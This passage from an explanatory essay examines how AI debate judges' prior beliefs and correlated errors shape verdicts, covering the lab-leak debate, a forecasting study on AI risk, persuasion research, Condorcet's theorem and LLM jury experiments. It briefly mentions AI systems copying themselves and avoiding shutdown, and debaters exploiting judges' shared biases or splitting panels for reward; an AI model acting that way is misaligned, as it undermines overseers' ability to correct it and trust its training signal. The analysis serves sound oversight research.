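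Miller was also an exceptional debater. Wilf conceded in his closing argument that Miller knew much more about the subject and was perhaps the best-informed person in the world on it. Nobody repeated the debate with different people, so we can't separate the strength of the evidence from Miller's skill. Users of a prediction market seem to have distinguished between the two. They first gave Wilf's side a 70% chance of winning the debate, then moved strongly towards Miller as the videos came out. In a separate market on whether a lab leak had happened, the probability fell only from about 70% to 60%, though many people betting in it may not have watched the debate.

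More evidence has not ended the dispute. After the debate, researchers reported a possible intermediate strain of the virus, and early drafts of a relevant research proposal became public. Wilf and his colleague Yuri Deigin thought it notable that all the new evidence favoured them, while Miller had an answer to each item. Alexander suspects that people on either side of any dispute will think later evidence supports them. Biased assimilation would explain this, but so would Benoît and Dubra's theory, since the new evidence was of a familiar kind and people could interpret it using the same auxiliary beliefs.

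New Bayesian analyses have continued to appear. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025) discusses one by the economist Andrew Levin, who used data on the location and timing of cases and on animals. Michael Weissman, whose own Bayesian analysis had earlier favoured a lab leak, criticised Alexander's reasoning line by line in *Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. In an August manuscript, Weissman (2026) argues that cases were already fairly widespread before the first ones linked to the market. If so, the market cluster would lose most of its value as evidence. The scientific question has a correct answer, but nobody has found evidence that both sides accept as settling it, so we can't score the judges.

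### Eight weeks of discussion about AI risk

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute describe another long dispute in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposed views work together to find out why they disagree. The participants already disagreed strongly about how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100.

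Eleven participants were concerned about this risk and eleven were sceptical. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks in 2023, both groups read background material, talked online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

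| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The concerned group's odds were about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. There was no comparison group, so this small change might not have come from the discussion.

If the two groups agreed about how to read new evidence, a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring the median concerned participant to 50%, while the median sceptic would need a ratio of more than 800 to get there. The groups looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and found few that would be settled soon. One of the best was whether METR, an evaluation organisation, would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about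 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of roughly 20.

The groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe effects over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median sceptic put the probability at 30% and the median concerned participant at 40%. Much of the disagreement was about how quickly the world changes and how well people adapt, and each group's general view of this affected how it read almost every argument. Rosenberg and colleagues also found some evidence that the participants had understood each other and engaged enough.

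These general views are auxiliary beliefs, and they are harder to debate than a regulator's record because no single fact settles them. The study can't show whether the participants held them rationally. It also provides little evidence of how common such deep disagreement is, because the researchers selected participants for their disagreement.

The institute had found a similar pattern in its larger 2022 forecasting tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts tried to persuade each other. At the end, the median AI expert put the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

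In 2025, after some of the tournament's short-term questions had been resolved, the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. An observer who treated the two groups' forecasts as rival theories should have multiplied the odds in favour of the experts' theory by 3.7 after this result. Across all the resolved questions, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and people's short-term accuracy was barely related to their views on long-term risk. A developer therefore couldn't use these results to decide which group would better judge a debate about extinction.

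### Thousands of online arguments

Online debates involve much less time and expertise, but there are many more of them. In *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion* (2018), Durmus and Cardie studied a website where users debated each other and other users voted. Voters recorded which side they agreed with before and after reading a debate, and many listed their political and religious views in their profiles. Durmus and Cardie found that these views mattered more than the debaters' language in predicting which side would persuade a voter.

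This setting is close to having two judges read one transcript, because several voters could read the same finished debate. But a person's religion can affect a vote through priors, trust in particular sources, reasoning errors or values. Many of the debates covered topics such as abortion, on which no verdict is simply correct. The voters also chose which debates to read.

*Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, can award the reply that persuaded them a badge called a delta. The data covered 3,051 posts and more than 293,000 comments. The researchers used language models to label ten kinds of persuasive strategy in the replies, then tested which ones predicted a delta.

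| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

A positive coefficient means that the strategy made a delta more likely, and all five results are statistically significant. The coefficients come from a model in which a strategy's effect also depends on a language model's forecast for the conversation. Those forecasts were poor and, even after adjustment, scored slightly worse than the researchers' simple reference forecast.

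Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a direct challenge may draw on the background beliefs people disagree about, while a concession makes the author more willing to trust the speaker. This would fit Freeborn's earlier model of factions. If they are right, an honest debater might do better by first conceding the parts of the judge's view that are correct.

But the data fit other explanations. A replier who already agrees with most of a post can concede more, and the post's author doesn't have to change their view as much. Authors may also award deltas for small qualifications, which are easier to accept from a friendly reply. The language models' labels add uncertainty, because the models could label a reply "logical reasoning" when it only mentioned some evidence. Nobody assigned the strategies at random, so the negative coefficient for evidence doesn't show that evidence made people less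 likely to change their minds.

The forum also has only one judge per post, the author, so it can't show whether two people would have responded differently to the same reply. Freeborn and colleagues begin with an example that does involve a shared audience. In September 2018, millions of Americans watched Christine Blasey Ford accuse Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the Supreme Court, of sexual assault, and watched him deny it. Polls before and after the hearing gave these results:

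| Whom people believed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | 32% | 45% |
| Kavanaugh | 26% | 33% |
| Unsure | 42% | 22% |

Afterwards, 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. The table mostly shows undecided people choosing a side, which Kuhn and Lao would call articulating a position, though Freeborn and colleagues describe it as opinions moving apart. The division along party lines suggests that political beliefs affected how people interpreted the testimony. It does not show whether those beliefs changed whom people trusted or made them want one answer to be true.

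## Whether a panel of disagreeing judges finds the truth

When judges disagree about the same transcript, a developer has to combine their verdicts into one reward. The obvious method is a majority vote, and the classic argument for it is a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and the judges err independently, a majority is right more often than any one of them, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

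For seven judges who are each right with probability p:

P(majority right) = 35p⁴(1 − p)³ + 21p⁵(1 − p)² + 7p⁶(1 − p) + p⁷

The four terms are the chances that exactly four, five, six or seven judges are right. Seven judges who are each right 60% of the time give a correct majority 71% of the time, and 101 such judges give one 98% of the time. The theorem also implies that larger panels do worse when each judge is usually wrong. If each is right 45% of the time, seven judges give a correct majority 39% of the time, and 101 judges 16%. Real panels could be this inaccurate. In the technology experiment by Carro and colleagues, people with a false general belief were right 44% of the time after a debate.

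### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Judges are independent in Condorcet's sense if, once we know the right answer, one judge's mistake tells us nothing about whether another will make it too. To measure how far LLM judges fall short of this, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrowed a formula from survey statistics:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

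Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. This is what the formula gives for seven judges who are each right 60% of the time:

| Error correlation | Independent judges the panel is worth | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 62% |
| 0.95 | 1.04 | 60% |

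The last column comes from a model that *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) used to predict the accuracy of LLM juries. In the model, each question has its own chance of receiving a correct vote. When errors are highly correlated, that chance is close to 1 on some questions and close to 0 on others, so extra judges mostly repeat the first one's answer.

Shared priors produce this pattern. Seven judges who all start at Ruth's 10% will all miss a real flaw, however carefully they read, unless they think the evidence is more than nine times as likely if the flaw exists as if it doesn't. A shared auxiliary belief can have the same effect. For example, judges who all trust a captured regulator will misread the same reports. The judges also read the same transcript, which can lead them all into the same error. If the honest debater forgot its best argument,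 adding more judges won't make up for the omission.

Opposed priors cause a different problem. Suppose four judges think like Omar and three like Ruth, and the evidence in a series of debates is too weak to change either side's verdict. The two camps disagree every time, so their errors have a correlation of 1 within each camp and −1 between the camps. The average over all 21 pairs is −1/7, which makes the panel equivalent to 49 independent judges under the formula. But the panel always returns Omar's verdict, and replacing one of the judges who think like him with one who thinks like Ruth would reverse every decision. Kohli also uses a second measure, which doesn't assume that all pairs are about equally correlated. It is the number of judges divided by the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and it gives the correct result for this panel, which is one judge.

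If a developer instead draws seven judges at random from a population in which 60% think like Omar, 71% of panels will return his verdict, by the same arithmetic. The theorem then describes how reliably a panel matches the majority opinion of the population, which may be wrong.

### Correlated errors among language models

Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If judges of the same quality had made independent errors, their majority vote would have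 been right about 94% of the time. On two similar sets of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

Choosing models from different companies did little to make their errors less similar. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

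People seem to err more independently. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones. However, the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and draws their labels from a common pool, so it would miss a group of people who share a belief and err together on many questions.

Yang and colleagues tested juries made up of repeated answers from one model, like the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues used as a training reward. The error correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. Juries of one, three and five answers from the smallest Qwen3 model were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. Mixing model families did not make the errors independent here either.

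In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had 16 small models mark solutions against a reference answer, then formed ten three-model juries from the best five. The best jury scored 89.61% and the best single model 89.55%. The researchers infer that the top models share most of their mistakes, but they didn't measure correlations.

### Panels of people who have read a debate

In a 2026 theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce this danger. The idea is plausible because an argument that exploits one judge's weakness may fail on others. It works only if the judges have different weaknesses, and Voudouris and colleagues warn that a majority with a shared bias will preserve its error.

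Carro and colleagues tested panels on their technology questions. Their human panels are the 72 groups of three that they put together after people had judged alone, half with a majority holding the true general belief and half with a majority holding the false one. They built the LLM panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with assigned beliefs. The table shows how often each kind of panel was right before and after the debate:

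| Panel and voting rule | Mostly true beliefs | Mostly false beliefs | All panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, majority | 66.7% to 83.3% | 19.4% to 41.7% | 43.1% to 62.5% |
| Three people, weighted by confidence | 72.2% to 86.1% | 19.4% to 44.4% | 45.8% to 65.3% |
| Three copies of Claude, majority | 88.9% to 95.5% | 12.1% to 12.1% | 50.5% to 53.8% |
| Seven copies of Claude, majority | 88.4% to 91.9% | 16.7% to 20.7% | 52.5% to 56.3% |

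The rise from 43.1% to 62.5% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the debate caused most of it. Individual members of these groups improved by 13 points on average, so voting accounts for only about 6 of the 19 points. Voting amplifies the majority view, so it made the groups less accurate than single judges while most people were wrong and more accurate once most were right.

The final figure is close to what Condorcet's theorem predicts. In this study, 58.6% of all the people who judged a debate alone were right afterwards, and three independent judges with that accuracy would give a correct majority 62.8% of the time. But there were only 72 groups, so the margin of error is about 11 points, and the data are also consistent with no gain in accuracy from voting.

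Who sat on the panel mattered far more than the voting rule. After the debate, panels with mostly true beliefs were right twice as often as panels with mostly false beliefs. The panels with mostly false beliefs were still wrong in most cases.

Discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one condition, 127 people read a debate, answered alone and then talked online in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% after. Six people changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. In another condition, 105 people each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change small enough to be easily explained by chance.

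### Panels of language models with assigned beliefs

The LLM panels' verdicts depended even more on who sat on them. The two kinds of three-judge panel read the same debates and differed by one member. One kind was right 95.5% of the time and the other 12.1%, so changing one judge's belief would have reversed the verdict in at least 83% of debates. Panels of seven were not significantly better than panels of three under any rule. Adding judges in the same proportions gives each camp more votes but no new information.

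Carro and colleagues also let the models discuss their verdicts for three rounds. Discussion did not help panels of only Claude, and accuracy in those with seven members fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In diverse panels of seven, which mixed five models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). A similar rise in diverse panels of three was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

One reason for the difference is how judges respond to being outnumbered. In three-judge Claude panels, judges in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. Minority judges with a true belief gave up a right answer somewhat more often than those with a false belief gave up a wrong one. This pattern reversed in diverse panels, and in panels of seven, minority judges with a false belief corrected themselves 28% of the time, while those with a true belief gave up a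 right answer 11% of the time.

Mixing models may not have caused the improvement. Carro and colleagues point out that the diverse panels also had varied demographic personas, so either change could be responsible. Judges assigned false beliefs in these panels also followed those beliefs less closely from the start, which may have made them easier to correct. The researchers did not test voting in diverse panels. The debaters defended assigned statements and were not trained against the panel, so the results apply to average debates and can't show how well a panel would judge a debater that had learned to exploit it.

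Requiring three copies of Claude to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022). Under this requirement, minority judges gave in 54% of the time. Part of the drop, however, comes from the scoring, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel that failed to agree as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and the number of correct panels fell by 19, so these failures could account for most of the loss. A developer who discarded those debates might have seen little drop in accuracy.

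Laddha and colleagues found more consistent evidence against discussion. Their models exchanged critiques for up to five rounds before reaching a verdict, and every configuration did worse than its strongest member alone. The researchers suggest that when the answer is only "correct" or "incorrect", models can share little except their confidence, which can spread a wrong verdict.

### Majority votes and weighted votes

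A majority vote is the simplest rule, since it needs only the verdicts. It is reasonable when judges err for unrelated reasons, such as tiredness or careless reading, but it does not help when their errors come from a shared belief. It also hides how the panel divided, so a vote of seven to nothing produces the same training reward as a vote of four to three.

Weighting votes by confidence was the most accurate human protocol in the study by Carro and colleagues, but its advantage over a simple majority came from two of the 72 groups. Weighting is risky when judges have false beliefs. Among LLM judges, confidence rose by 10 points when an answer agreed with the assigned belief but by only 3.5 when it was right, so judges with false beliefs were usually less sure of their right answers than of their wrong ones. Weighting also meant that a confident minority could outvote the majority. In panels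 of seven, it raised accuracy from 21% to 43% when most members had a false belief, but lowered it from 92% to 81% when most had a true one.

AISI raises the related open question of whether developers should give less weight to judgements a rater is unsure of, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. The second option requires a track record for each rater. For independent judges, the best weight is the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge is right. A judge who is right 80% of the time then outvotes three who are each right 60% of the time, and the vote of a judge who is right 45% of the time counts slightly towards the opposite answer.

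Kohli tried a simpler version, weighting each model by its measured accuracy. This raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. No set of weights can help much if the accurate judges make the same mistakes as the others. A judge's good track record may also not carry over to the disputed topic.

A developer could instead combine the judges' readings of the evidence. Ruth and Omar gave opposite verdicts, but both assigned the transcript a likelihood ratio of 4, which the developer can work out from their probabilities before and after the debate. If 30% of such programs are known to have flaws, the developer can use 30% as the prior and apply that ratio, which gives the panel a single verdict of a 63% probability of a flaw. This method removes disagreements that come only from priors. It would not help with the two judges who had ratios of 2.85 and 0.74 because they disagreed about the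 regulator. The geometric mean of their ratios, 1.45, is a compromise that neither judge believes.

### Requiring agreement between opposed judges

Another rule is to accept a verdict only if judges who started with opposed beliefs both reach it. If the debate has persuaded a judge who started out believing the opposite, the verdict probably doesn't depend on one side's prior.

The discussions between one person and two language models provide a small test. One model had a true belief and the other a false one. Carro and colleagues report how often each model was right and how often the two agreed, so we can calculate how often they agreed on the right answer. The percentages correspond to 86 pairs of verdicts. For comparison, the first row gives the unanimous verdicts in Kohli's panel, whose members had no assigned beliefs.

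| Judges who had to agree | Verdicts kept | Right when they agreed | Right on average, all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, sentence pairs | 32% | 91% | 72% (majority vote) |
| Two opposed models, before the debate | 36% | 58% | 53% |
| Two opposed models, after the debate | 34% | 97% | 66% |
| Two opposed models, after discussion | 34% | 69% | 56% |

After the debate, the two models agreed on the right answer 28 times and on the wrong one once. They rarely shared an error because the model with the true belief was right in 85 of the 86 cases. Agreement is less reliable with weaker judges. After a debate, people with true general beliefs were right 70% of the time, and people with false ones 44%. If one person from each group judged and their errors were independent, they would agree on 48% of debates and be right in 65% of those. That is better than their average of 57% but worse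 than the judge with the true belief alone, whom the developer usually can't identify.

The last row suggests that a developer should collect verdicts before the judges talk. Discussion left the number of agreements unchanged but made them much less reliable, with nine of the 29 wrong. The researchers had told each model which answer to argue for in the discussion, which may also have affected its final verdict.

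The rule discards about two-thirds of the debates in these examples, and those are the ones on which background beliefs matter most. The debaters would therefore receive little training on contested questions. A debater that chooses its own answer would also learn to propose answers that both camps already find acceptable.

### Returning no verdict and debating the disagreement

When a panel splits, the developer learns that the verdict may depend on who was asked. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right 91% of the time when the models were unanimous and 63% when any of them disagreed. Unanimity is still weaker evidence than it appears. The models were wrong in 9% of unanimous cases, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong in only about 0.02%. Withholding a verdict when the panel splits keeps disputed verdicts out of the training signal, but it doesn't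 prevent errors that come from mistaken beliefs all the judges share.

The developer also has to decide what reward the debaters receive when the panel reaches no verdict. If each receives half, a debater that expects to lose can gain by dividing the panel, for example by casting doubt on a source that only some of the judges trust. If neither receives anything, that debater no longer gains by dividing the panel, but an honest debater can lose its reward whenever its opponent confuses one judge.

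The developer could find out what divides the judges and hold a second debate about that, for example about the regulator's record, instead of discarding the first debate. The topic would then depend on where the judges disagree, whereas in the protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues the debaters choose which subclaim to pursue. After the second debate, the first panel could reconsider its verdict, or the developer could ask new judges who accept its result.

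If the judges have stated their priors and their trust in the main sources beforehand, the developer can also tell whether they split because they started from different views or because some of them read carelessly. Like-minded judges who split four to three may need only a clearer transcript or another round of argument.

Carro and colleagues did not test second debates, so the case for them rests on Bayesian models such as the regulator example. The number of debates needed depends on how often the second debate also ends in a split. If two-thirds of all debates ended in a split, and each split led to one more debate, the developer would need three debates on average to reach agreement. Some chains of debates would be much longer, and a developer with a limited budget would have to stop them without a verdict.
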